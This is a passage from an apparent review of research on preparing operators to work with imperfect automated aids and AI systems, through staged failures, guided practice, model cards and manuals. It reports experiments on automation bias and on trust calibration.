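However, students who had seen the aid miss faults became more careful only about that kind of failure. They looked at the readings about a third more often while no alarm was on, but they didn't check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault, 74 per cent of all the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues report the opposite result from an earlier experiment in their laboratory. In that experiment the aid had given wrong diagnoses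 during training, and the trainees later checked its diagnoses more carefully but did not look at the readings more while no alarm was on.

A longer experiment, which tested 45 people a week after training, supports the same conclusion. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to accepting its wrong diagnoses. Training also gave the groups different levels of trust, but those differences disappeared during the three-hour test.

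Learning so selectively is partly sensible. An aid that is bad at noticing faults may still be good at naming them, and someone who distrusted all of its functions after one failure would waste a lot of effort. But because people learn this way, trainers have to stage a failure of every function that matters, as Bahner and colleagues recommend. An opaque system may also fail in ways that nobody has found yet.

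*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports a larger experiment with 88 students and an aid that carried out the repair itself once the student confirmed it. Every session ended with a wrong diagnosis, and half of the students had also met one at the start. Of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail, nine followed the wrong advice, compared with two of the 44 who had (p < 0.03).

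The early failure affected checking for longer than it affected trust. Trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but over the whole session the students who had met the failure looked at 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent among the others. This is encouraging, since most trainers would want an operator who trusts a good aid and still checks it. But the longest sessions lasted only about two hours. Both of the students who followed the wrong advice despite an earlier failure had seen 20 correct diagnoses in between, while nobody did so after only five. Their caution may have faded, but with only two people the pattern could also be due to chance.

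Checking the readings did not always stop students from following wrong advice. Of the 11 who followed it, five had looked at every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. When the researchers questioned them straight afterwards, four of the five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. A supervisor who reviewed only the log of clicks would have concluded that all five had checked properly.

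Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from relying too heavily on automated advice. The later experiment weakens that conclusion a little, because one early failure cut the error rate from about 20 per cent to about 5.

The simulation also made failures unusually easy to recognise. A wrong repair left a warning light red, so the students soon found out that the aid had been wrong. A drone pilot gets no such signal when the drone flies past a threat without detecting it, so the pilot can count the flight as a success.

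### When one failure puts people off

Staged failures can also frighten people away from a good system. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect it to be perfect and so give each error too much weight. Suppose an aid is right in 199 cases out of 200, and an operator working alone is right in 190. An operator who refuses the aid after one bad experience will make ten mistakes where the aid would have made one, so refusing it is the worse choice unless the aid's one mistake would be a disaster.

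Such distrust can last because it keeps people from seeing evidence against it. Hertwig and Wulff describe the hot-stove effect, named after a cat that sits on a hot stove once and never goes near a stove again, even a cold one. Likewise, an operator who switches the aid off never sees it work. The Berlin students kept working with theirs, so their trust could recover. A trainer who stages a failure should therefore follow it with a good number of ordinary cases before letting anyone choose whether to use the system.

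Telling people about the failure beforehand also seems to help. In Beggiato's simulator, drivers given the correct description trusted the car more and more, even though they met the problems they had read about. Drivers warned of problems that never occurred started with less trust, but theirs grew too. Among drivers given the idealised description, trust fell steadily over the three drives and did not recover. A manufacturer that leaves weaknesses out of the manual may gain some trust at first and lose more later. Beggiato concludes that trial and error alone is not enough to build stable trust.

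Staged failures also give people a distorted sample. If an aid fails once in 200 real uses but in two of ten practice cases, trainees see it fail 40 times as often as it normally would. The trainer can tell them the true rate, but if experience influences people more than stated figures, some will still finish training expecting frequent failures. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues could not reveal this problem, because the aid went on to fail on three of the 14 faults in the test, so trainees who expected frequent failures were right.

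### Keeping a warning alive

Documentation can warn people about failures they have never encountered, and they can read it before they first use the system, when a warning has the most effect. However, they tend to remember the limits they later run into and forget the others. Trainers can combine documentation with hands-on exposure by staging a failure that the manual describes, so that trainees experience what they have read about. This works best for failures that testers have already found, and a trainer with time for only a few has to choose which ones to stage.

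The effect of even a vivid lesson fades. Hertwig and Wulff describe research on young drivers who had been in a severe crash. For at least two months afterwards, they made fewer rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns. In the third month their risky driving rebounded, though it stayed below its old level. If the caution that follows a real crash starts to fade within months, the caution that follows a simulated failure is unlikely to last for years without a repeat.

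Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding users of a system's limits from time to time, for instance through a tutoring system, though their experiment did not test this. Such reminders arrive after months of safe use, when users give warnings less weight. They would probably do more good just before the conditions they describe. For example, a pilot has more reason to read that the recogniser misses snow-covered vehicles before a first flight over snow than in summer.

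## Can practice be designed to teach where a system fails?

A trainer who can stage only a few failures needs to choose the ones that will teach the most. A lesson wastes time if trainees already allow for the weakness it covers, or if it is so narrow that they will never use it. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) describe a strict form of guided practice in which software calculates which cases to use.

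### Choosing the lessons

To choose well, the software needs a model of how people learn from examples. Mozannar and colleagues assume that everyone starts with a habit, or prior, such as letting the AI answer whenever a question looks hard. In their model, a person facing a new case after some lessons tries to recall a similar one and do what that lesson taught. If they can't recall one, they fall back on the habit. Copying the answer from the most similar known cases is called a nearest-neighbour rule.

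In symbols, z is the new case and r(z) is the person's decision, which is 1 for using the AI's answer and 0 for relying on their own:

r(z) = vote(B(z)), if at least one lesson applies

r(z) = g₀(z), if no lesson applies

Here g₀ is the habit and B(z) is the set of lessons that apply. Lesson i applies if K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ, where K measures how similar the new case seems to the lesson's example, and γᵢ is the similarity a person requires before using that lesson. If lessons that apply conflict, the person gives more weight to the closer ones.

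Suppose a pilot has learned to distrust a target recogniser on snow-covered vehicles and to trust it on vehicles on roads. The pilot applies a lesson only when a new case has a similarity of at least 0.5 to the example that taught it. A truck on a snowy road has a similarity of 0.8 to the snow example and 0.6 to the road example. Both lessons apply, so the pilot follows the one with the closer example and checks the truck. A pilot who thought the snow lesson was only about deep drifts might require a similarity of 0.9 for it. That pilot would apply only the road lesson and trust the recogniser. Trainees therefore have to learn which cases each lesson covers, as well as what to do in them.

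The software adds lessons one at a time. It simulates a learner who follows the formula, counts the learner's mistakes on a set of cases with known answers, and adds the lesson that would remove the most mistakes. If a snow lesson would remove 12 mistakes, an ice lesson 10 and a fog lesson 7, it picks snow first. If many of the icy cases are also snowy, the ice lesson might then remove only 3 more, and the software would pick fog next.

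Programmers call this a greedy method because it takes the best next step without planning ahead. Mozannar and colleagues prove that it achieves at least 63 per cent of the greatest possible reduction in mistakes if all the cases a lesson covers call for the same decision. The proof applies to learners who follow the formula, but real trainees may not follow it.

The method also works much better if the software has information on which cases people get wrong on their own. In one simulation, learners with no lessons scored 16.7 percentage points below the best possible policy. Thirty lessons cut this gap to 6.4 points when the software had full information, but only to 13.5 when it lacked information on where people went wrong.

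### What people learned from nine lessons

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on 150 online workers, who answered questions about short Wikipedia passages. The researchers had deleted a helpful sentence from each passage, so some questions were hard or impossible to answer from the text. They simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others.

Fifty of the workers took nine lessons, each with four steps. They answered a question or let the AI answer it, then found out whether they and the AI were right. Next they saw one case where the lesson applied and one where it didn't, along with ten words typical of the topic. Finally, they wrote a rule in their own words. One such rule was that the AI is "bad at chemistry and flowers, but not on geology or geography".

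In the test, they answered 15 questions without feedback, with their own rules on the screen. They could press a button to use the AI's answer, but couldn't see that answer first. A second group of 50 had lessons chosen by another method, without contrasting cases. The third group had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The scores below are out of 100 and include partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

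| | Nine lessons | Lessons chosen another way | No lessons, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

Overall, people who took the nine lessons did no better than people who had no lessons but could see the AI's answer. The comparison put the lessons at a disadvantage, because someone who sees an answer can check it against the passage. However, most real systems show their answers, so an employer needs to know what lessons add when the answer is visible, which this trial can't establish.

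The lessons helped people more than the other method's did. The researchers read the rules that participants wrote and judged that 25 of the 50 people in the first group had drawn the right lessons, compared with 14 of 50 in the second (p = 0.02). Of the other 25 in the first group, 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong thing, such as the type of question, and 11 wrote rules that made no sense.

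The 25 people who drew the right lessons scored 62.8 overall, against 53.5 for the other 25. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that people do better when they draw the right lessons. But careful workers probably write better rules and also read passages more closely, so they might have scored higher without any lessons. Most of the gap came from questions people answered themselves, on which the two groups scored 73.9 and 60.6. They scored 53.4 and 50.0 on questions they left to the AI, where knowing its weak topics should have helped most.

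### Rules that people wrote and then ignored

A score of 53.4 on delegated questions is surprisingly low for people who knew which topics the AI was good at. The AI was right on seven of each person's 15 questions, so someone who delegated at random would score about 46.7. Someone who followed accurate rules perfectly would delegate only questions the AI could answer and score 100. The people with accurate rules delegated about eight questions each, and the AI got nearly half of them wrong.

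Workers may have had sensible reasons for using the AI on topics where it was usually wrong. Those who couldn't find the answer in the passage lost nothing by trying it, and pressing the button was quicker than searching the text. The rules were on the screen, so forgetting them can't be the main explanation.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) identifies three ways feedback about an AI can fail. People may not change their stated beliefs about the AI, may change them too little, or may change them without changing how much they rely on it. The workers with accurate rules seem to fit the third case. More explanation would probably not have helped them much, because they could already state the rule. They might have needed practice in using it, for instance by saying before each question whether the AI was likely to answer correctly.

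### Finding the lessons in people's mistakes

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) improved the method and tried it with a real neural network. People decided whether blurred photographs taken from cars contained a traffic light. The network gave its own answer, a confidence score and a box around anything it had detected.

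The researchers first had 25 people judge photographs alone and then with the network's help. Software used their decisions to find groups of similar photographs, called regions, where people would have done better by relying on the network more or less than they did. The lessons depended on people's habits as well as the network's weaknesses. For example, if the network did poorly on photographs taken at night but people already ignored its help on them, they didn't need a lesson on night driving.

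A language model then described each region in words. One region contained photographs of empty highways at night, but the first description didn't mention that they were empty. The software searched for a photograph outside the region that fitted the description well, and found a city street full of cars. It also searched for one inside the region that fitted badly, then prompted the model for a new description. After two rounds, the description mentioned an "uncongested highway". Trainees no longer had to write the rule themselves, which half of the people in the earlier trial had failed to do correctly.

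In each lesson, trainees judged a photograph, learned whether they and the network were right, and then saw a description of the photograph's region. They also saw more photographs from the region, a recommendation to use or ignore the network there, and how accurate people and the network were. At the end, they repeated any lesson they had answered wrongly.

Everyone in the trial, including people who got no lessons, began by trying a few examples and reading a card about the network. Like a model card, it described the training data, overall accuracy and the kinds of photograph on which accuracy was unusual. About 50 people in each group then judged 20 photographs. Because everyone had read the card, the trial tests what guided practice adds to documentation.

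| What people had after reading the card | Correct answers | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 77.2% | 7.8 |
| Practice with feedback, but no descriptions of regions | 80.4% | 6.8 |
| Recommendations on screen during the test, but no practice | 81.4% | 8.7 |
| Practice with descriptions of regions | 82.6% | 5.9 |
| Practice with descriptions, plus recommendations during the test | 79.9% | 7.6 |

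People who had the full lessons got about one more photograph in 20 right than people who had only read the card. This was the only significant improvement over the card alone (p = 0.042, corrected for multiple tests). People who had the full lessons also did better than the network, which scored 79.0 per cent, and people working without it, who scored 78.5 per cent.

Mozannar and colleagues infer that the descriptions made the practice effective, because practice without them produced no significant gain. But they didn't compare the two kinds of practice directly. The published margins of error suggest that, if both worked equally well, a gap of 2.2 points or more would appear about one time in four. The practice without descriptions also used regions found by a different algorithm, so even a clear gap could have come from the algorithm rather than the descriptions.

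Recommendations on the screen are a kind of documentation that people read when they need it. They worked about as well as practice, as far as we can tell from a trial of this size, but people who used them took three seconds longer on each photograph, an increase of almost 50%. That delay might matter little to someone checking photographs at a desk, but a pilot may not have time for it.

The method can't teach failures that are missing from its cases. In their technical tests, Mozannar and colleagues required a region to contain at least 1 per cent of the cases, so a condition that occurred once in 200 photographs could not become a lesson by itself. To teach rare failures, someone still has to know about them and deliberately add them to the practice.

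### Why the lessons failed on general knowledge

The same researchers also tested their method on people answering multiple-choice questions, on subjects from algebra to public relations, with advice from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. People who had only read the card got 75.0 per cent right, and people who had also taken lessons got 74.4 per cent. Those who saw recommendations without lessons got 69.8 per cent, though this drop could be due to chance.

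One reason may be that people had little to gain from ignoring the model. It was right 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent for people working alone. Even in a subject where the model is right only half the time, a person who is also right half the time gains nothing by overruling it.

The lessons may also have been poor. One description warned that the model was often wrong on "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics", which seems too broad to be useful. The paper's illustration shows this warning beside a question about inherited traits that the model answered correctly.

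Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated both explanations in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They first checked whether the model's errors had any pattern worth teaching. Such a pattern has to account for a good share of all errors, and the model has to fail often when it applies. Among the health questions, two subjects met this standard and together contained 36.7 per cent of the errors.

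The software was not very good at finding patterns of error. Stringham and colleagues rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how closely its descriptions matched known patterns. The method from the 2023 trial never averaged above 3.25. A simpler method, which gave a language model all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, scored up to 4.47.

They then repeated the teaching with 20 people, using the original descriptions, but this time participants only had to say whether they would use the model for each question, not answer it. Eighteen of the 20 did better after the lessons than before (p = 0.0009). Some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions again, since they were the same both times and no comparison group repeated them without lessons.

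Some lessons backfired, which the average doesn't show. People's accuracy in anticipating the model's failures rose from 13 to 87 per cent on questions about global facts, but fell from 64 to 12 per cent on questions about moral scenarios. Accuracy rose in ten of the 15 subjects and fell in four. Most of the subjects that improved were named in the lessons. In the others, people seem to have applied a description to questions it didn't fit, like the pilot who misjudges how widely the snow lesson applies.

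### Learning the job or learning the AI?

Practice can also make people better at the task itself without teaching them anything about the AI. Hurault, Jarry and colleagues tested this with 40 French military aircrew in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (2026). In a virtual-reality cockpit, the aircrew flew low over hills while drones proposed targets. Each proposal included a picture and a statement of where the target lay relative to a landmark, and the aircrew had ten seconds to decide whether the two matched.

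After a first flight, 18 of them spent 45 minutes at an ordinary computer judging 160 such proposals, with feedback after each. The other 22 did no training. When everyone flew again 24 hours later, the trained group's error rate fell from 48 to 25 per cent, and the untrained group's from 51 to 43 per cent. The trained group's average time per decision fell from 7.5 to 6.0 seconds, and the untrained group's from 7.9 to 7.1 seconds.

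Half of the statements were false, so both groups had started at about chance level. The training taught a useful skill, but it could not teach the crew when to doubt a drone, because the false statements followed no pattern the crew was meant to learn. The crew would presumably have improved just as much at checking a human observer's reports. One advantage of this skill over knowledge of a system's weak spots is that it should remain useful after the software changes.

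But skill at a task only partly protects people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

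The traffic-light trial doesn't separate these two kinds of learning. Feedback on blurred photographs could have taught people to recognise traffic lights, as well as when to trust the network. Ten or so lessons is little practice at recognising them, but it could still be enough to produce a gain of one photograph in 20. The researchers could have checked by testing people without the network. If trained people still did better than untrained people, the training had improved their skill at the task itself. Giving trained people a second network with different weaknesses would test whether they had learned the weaknesses of the first, because rules learned for one network should mislead them about the other.

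A third possibility is to teach good habits of working with an aid. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) had people judge how ships were moving, with help from a machine-learning aid. At first, participants had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. Once they could choose, they did less of both than in training, but still performed better than in trials without the aid. Some of that improvement may have come from the aid itself, so the result only modestly supports the training. It also suggests that people won't fully keep up a good habit once nobody requires it.

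### Coping with a teammate that fails

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, compared training in teamwork with training about the agent's weaknesses. In each of 30 teams, two people worked as navigator and photographer on a simulated drone. They believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a researcher following a script.

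All the teams studied slides and flew a practice mission. Ten teams had what Johnson and colleagues call trust-calibration training. Their slides warned that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes. During the practice mission, the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher told the team to send the message again. Another ten teams had coordination training. Their slides encouraged them to share essential information, and in the practice mission the pilot sent or asked for that information after 20 seconds instead of 60. The last ten teams had only basic training.

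The pilot later misunderstood messages, set the wrong speed and altitude, and in one mission flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. Teams with coordination training overcame more of these failures than teams with basic training (p = 0.024). Teams with trust-calibration training did not, although they were the ones who had learned that the pilot might fail.

The warning did affect trust in the pilot. Among teams that received it, trust held steady over the five missions and ended higher than in either of the other groups. This effect appeared on a single question about trust but not on a longer questionnaire.

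One possible reason the warning did not help teams handle failures is that it gave them no new options. Only the pilot could steer the drone, so the others had to keep working with it or give up. The training also showed them just one kind of failure, a slow reply, and they later faced quite different ones. This result is consistent with the Berlin experiments, in which people became careful only about the kind of failure they had practised.

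The coordination result deserves some caution too. Johnson and colleagues had expected that training to help with equipment failures, such as a blank screen, but it made no difference to those. A companion analysis by Johnson, Demir and colleagues found that the trained teams' habit of volunteering information appeared to weaken over time, so a habit learned in one 40-minute mission probably needs refreshing.

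### Reading and practising together

The surveillance experiment by Bowers and colleagues had no group that received both the document and the practice round, whereas in these trials everyone who practised had read something first. The traffic-light trial gives the best evidence that guided practice can add something to a document, but it can't show whether the card was necessary. Testing that would require a group that took the lessons without reading the card.

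The card in the trial described the network as a whole, while the region descriptions explained a case that the trainee had just seen. The region descriptions may be easier to learn from, since the reader already has an example in mind and may just have got it wrong. If so, a trainer could break up a long manual and hand out each warning straight after the exercise it explains. No group in the trial read the region descriptions in advance, so the trial did not test whether this timing helps.

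Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes judging this kind of preparation by what people do. A trainer would count how often trainees accept wrong advice, and how often they abandon a correct answer after seeing that advice. Lee would also test whether the training lasts and carries over to new cases and new versions of the model. The traffic-light trial measured accuracy and how often people pressed the button to use the network's answer, but it had no later test. The French aircrew did have a later test, but only after a day.

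In guided practice, somebody knows the right answer, which is often not the case in ordinary work. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the correct answer after each question soon matched their reliance on a language model to its accuracy. The researchers think such feedback may be rare in more realistic settings, and they expected people to adjust less without it. A pilot on a real mission may never find out whether the ship that the drone ignored was armed, but in a simulator, the instructor who put the ship there can tell them.

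## What should the document say, and will anyone read it?

Many operators will get no guided practice, only something to read. Most of the experiments described so far compared a whole document with another kind of training, so they couldn't show which sentences were worth including.

### A form written for other readers

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model card, a record of one or two pages that breaks down a model's test results by group and condition. The proposal followed the discovery that commercial face-recognition programs already in use made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. A single figure for overall accuracy would have hidden this problem. The paper's sample card for a smile detector showed that when the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for other groups.

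"Model Cards for Model Reporting" lists seven kinds of reader, including developers, policymakers, organisations choosing a model and people affected by its decisions. The list leaves out operators, whose job is simply to work with the model every day. Error rates help most of the listed readers decide whether to adopt, improve or regulate a model. Operators usually work with a model somebody else chose, and they have to decide whether to believe a particular output.

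A pilot can't read the chance that a flag is wrong directly from a recogniser's error rates, because it also depends on how many of the ships are armed. Suppose that, according to its card, a recogniser flags 90 per cent of armed ships and wrongly flags 5 per cent of unarmed ones. Among 200 ships, half of them armed, it raises 90 correct flags and five false ones, so one flag in 19 is wrong. If only 20 of the 200 are armed, it raises 18 correct flags and nine false ones, so one in three is wrong. The pilot should trust the same recogniser's flags much less in the second case, but few pilots will do this calculation in flight.

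Other parts of the card suit operators better. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to list unsuitable uses and conditions that could affect performance, such as poor lighting. They also showed why a card needs updating with every release. The first version of a program for rating the toxicity of online comments did badly on those containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but a later version treated such terms more evenly.

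Developers often leave out what an operator most needs. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the limitations and evaluation sections were among those most often left empty. The analysis also found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads, which suggests that they can help people choose a model but isn't evidence that they help people use it.

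Developers of large language models now publish cards far longer than two pages, often called system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, ran to about 120 pages. This detail helps researchers and regulators, but an operator would have to search for the few pages that matter to the job.

### Does it help to know how the thing works?

Almost everyone can use a telephone without knowing how the network connects a call. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, used this example to explain why knowing how a device works might be useless, but they found the intuition that it is useful just as strong. They tested the question by asking 40 people to make one of four lights flash on a control panel with a power switch, a selector and two buttons.

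Half of the participants first studied a text and a diagram explaining that the panel fired the phasers, or ray guns, of the starship *Enterprise*. Power flowed from the ship through a booster into two accumulators, and the selector determined which accumulator supplied the phasers. These participants had to pass a quiz on this before continuing. The other half learned nothing about the inside of the device. A computer then taught everyone the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for breakdowns.

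| | Told how it works | Taught by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct procedures, all three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct procedures, one week later | 78% | 71% |
| Trials in which people used a shortcut | 10% | 2% |

Some of the taught procedures contained unnecessary steps, so a shortcut was possible in a quarter of the trials. A week later, people who knew how the device worked took 48 per cent of the available shortcuts, compared with 16 per cent for the rote group.

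People who studied the explanation learned the ten procedures about 760 seconds faster in total, but studying it took them 1,141 seconds, so they needed about six minutes longer overall. The explanation helped later, when they made fewer mistakes and used better ways of doing the job.

The explanation did not help with every breakdown. In one, the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers wouldn't fire. The light meant that the accumulator was working and the phasers were broken, so switching to the other accumulator couldn't help. In the rote group, 90 per cent tried it anyway, as did about 80 per cent of the people who knew how the device worked. Like the workers who ignored their own rules about an AI's weak topics, those people had the relevant fact and didn't use it.

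In a second experiment, Kieras and Bovair asked ten people to work out the procedures for themselves. Over the first two rounds of breakdowns, the five who knew how the device worked averaged 8.8 actions per situation, and the other five averaged 16.9. The uninformed group pressed buttons with the power off, and some suspected the experimenters of changing the rules. But by their third round they needed only 8.2 actions, about as many as the informed group in its second. Hands-on exposure had made them nearly as efficient, but on a small device where mistakes had no consequences and every breakdown recurred, neither of which is true of a drone.

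Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, then investigated which facts had helped. Some of his 30 participants learned which control acted on which part and how the parts were connected. They averaged 6.3 actions per situation, compared with 21.0 for participants without this information. Giving the parts *Star Trek* names instead of dull ones made no difference.

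Five of the people without this information read a text of similar length about the phasers' imaginary physics, including antimatter and "energon rings". They averaged 17.7 actions, compared with 24.3 for five who read no explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, though a real benefit could easily go undetected with groups of five. But the difference was far smaller than the benefit of knowing what the controls did.

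Many model cards contain a lot of physics in this sense. A paragraph about a network's layers, even if accurate and interesting, doesn't let a pilot infer what to do when the drone turns north. A sentence about which of the pilot's orders limit the drone's choice of target is much more likely to help.

### What pathologists wanted to know

For *Hello AI* (2019), researchers interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the system's general strengths and limitations, as the players of the surveillance game did. They also asked what its designers had optimised it for and what its point of view was, such as whether it tended to grade cancers severely. They compared this information with what they learn about colleagues whose second opinions they seek.

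Members of the same team then tried to write such a document, as they report in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021). They gave pathologists two standard measures, precision (the share of positive results that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the system finds). The pathologists couldn't turn these into a plan for using the AI, partly because they didn't know their own error rates. If an AI is right about nine crushed tissue samples in ten, a doctor should rely on it only if the doctor is right less often.

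The team therefore compared the AI with general pathologists and found that it was particularly good at telling the mildest grade group of cancer from the next. They advised pathologists who were unsure between the two to consider the AI's suggestion carefully if it was the milder one. Participants later rated this advice the most useful part of the materials. Doctors already know when they are unsure, so they can apply it to the slide they are looking at.

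Nobody could yet answer some of the pathologists' questions, such as how the model performed on certain difficult kinds of tissue that weren't labeled in the data. The team later added labels, which helped improve both the model and the document. Engineers also had to pool what they individually knew about the model's odd mistakes, such as marking half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy. No pathologist would do that, and one who wasn't expecting it might stop trusting a model that was usually right.

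In a trial, twenty pathologists used the finished materials and received a short weekly summary as a reminder. They graded more accurately and faster with the AI than without it. This tested the AI but not the materials, because no group used the AI without reading them.

Interviews have a similar weakness, since people may ask for facts that wouldn't improve their decisions. Five years after the first pathologist interviews, researchers still knew too little about how to introduce AI to people without technical backgrounds, so Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and four students for *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*.

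### How much to disclose

Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested the effect of giving people short descriptions of how well an AI performed on particular kinds of case in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). Their 225 participants judged whether reviews were fake, or classified satellite images or birds. The descriptions could make people and AI more accurate together, both by helping people spot the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was strong. This is stronger evidence for listing an AI's weaknesses than interviews can provide.

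Disclosing the whole decision rule has had more mixed results. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021), each participant built a house in the building game Minecraft while a software partner gathered and crafted materials. The partner followed decision trees, which are flow charts of simple questions. Participants saw the full trees, a short phrase giving the partner's current decision, or no explanation.

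When 48 people only watched the game, both kinds of explanation improved their understanding of how the partner decided, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do.

The results changed when 30 other people had to build the house themselves. The 13 less skilled players finished sooner with the short phrase than with the trees or no explanation. The 17 more skilled players took longer with explanations than without. Paleja and colleagues suspect that, for these players, the attention the explanations required outweighed their benefit.

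"Skilled" here means quick at Minecraft, not knowledgeable about AI. The researchers also grouped the players only after finding two clusters in their solo building times, so another experiment would need to confirm the difference between the groups. Even so, an explanation that helps someone with nothing else to do can distract someone who is busy. That is a reason to put the full rule in a document people read beforehand and only a few words on the screen. People then have to remember the rule, which is easier if it is simple.

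### Rewriting one rule

Most participants in the surveillance experiment found the agent's two formulas too complex to use during play. One of them determines which part of the map the agent favours in Auto mode. Call the number of unidentified targets in the fullest quarter of the map n₁, and the number in the next fullest n₂. As Bowers and colleagues describe it, the rule amounts to this:

favour the fullest quarter, if n₁ − n₂ ≥ 7

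favour no quarter, otherwise

To qualify, a quarter must therefore have at least seven more targets than the next quarter, not just a cluster of seven. The formula's name, Density Ratio, is misleading because the rule uses a difference. For example, a quarter with 12 targets qualifies if the next has five, but not if the next has six.

An operator's version might read: *In Auto, the agent favours a quarter of the map only if that quarter has at least seven more unidentified targets than any other. To send the agent there sooner, choose that quarter yourself.* The second sentence matters as much as the first because it tells the operator which control to use when the rule is too slow.

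The document should say "at least seven more" rather than "far more", even though "far more" is easier to remember. One of the three quiz questions asked whether the agent would favour a quarter with six more targets than the others, and a reader who remembers only "far more" has to guess. Most people who had read the original card, which included the formula, got this question wrong.

The rewritten rule still leaves things out, so someone who has read only that rule can't predict every choice the agent makes in Auto mode. The agent recalculates only periodically, so it may turn some time after the numbers change. A second formula uses the agent's health and the number of hostile targets nearby to decide whether it should also look for weapons.

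The wording also obscures a consequence that would surprise most players. Suppose the fullest quarter has 12 unidentified targets, and the player is working in the next fullest, which has six. Identifying one target there raises the lead from six to seven, so the player's own success may cause the agent to set off across the map at its next update. A player could work this out from the formula at a desk, but would struggle to while dodging weapons, so the document should give it its own line. The formula can go in an appendix.

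Nobody has tested whether this version would teach people more than the original. An experimenter could easily find out by giving each version to half the readers and asking both groups about leads of six, seven and eight.

### Getting people to read

In all these experiments, participants read the material because a researcher gave it to them. Car owners get a manual that often runs to 300 to 500 pages, and nobody checks whether they open it. In *Is a flick-through enough?*, Oviedo-Trespalacios, Tichon and Briant (2021) analysed the information on driver assistance in owner's manuals and found the text far harder to read than readability guidelines recommend.

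In one study, 41 per cent of vehicle owners had not read their manual. Of the 78 people Leonard surveyed in 2001, only two had actively looked for safety information in theirs. Kaye and colleagues reported in 2022 that 55 per cent of drivers had learned about their driver-assistance features from the manual, and that a similar share had used trial and error. These figures are compatible, because someone can look up how to switch on cruise control without reading the page about its limits. They are also self-reported, so they may overstate how much people read.

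Manuals help less in practice than in a laboratory because some owners never read them. If a manual raises readers' knowledge by ten points and 41 per cent of owners never read it, the average gain among all owners is about six points. A law requiring manufacturers to supply instructions doesn't change this.

An air force or a hospital can order its staff to read a document, but a signed form doesn't show that they understood what they read. Kieras and Bovair made people repeat the material until they could answer every quiz question. All 11 people for whom detailed records survive gave a wrong answer at some point about what the main accumulator's light meant. Without the quiz, they would have started work with the mistake uncorrected, even though they were willing readers with a short text and a diagram.

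A quiz can also show where the document is at fault. The National Academies' *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025) includes an aid for finding content that may be inaccurate or confusing. A supplier could go further and have ten operators read a draft, then predict what the system will do in a few diagnostic cases. If seven of them make the same wrong prediction, the supplier should first try rewriting the relevant passage.

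## Do these findings carry over to systems that learn, change or hold a conversation?

The rewritten rule for the surveillance agent stays true as long as nobody changes the agent's code, and the starship control panel was just as dependable. Many people now work with a large language model, a neural network that learned to continue text, or an agent built on one, which can also read files, run programs and use websites. Nobody can write down the rule such a model follows. Its developer may replace it within months, and a correct answer to one question is weak evidence that the model will answer a similar one correctly.

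### What a document can still describe

An agent of this kind is partly ordinary software. The language model chooses what to do next, but the code around it supplies its tools, limits which files it can open and prompts the user for permission. A document can state those limits exactly, and users do get them wrong. One sentence in a manual could correct the person in the earlier example who thinks a coding agent can't read files listed in .gitignore.

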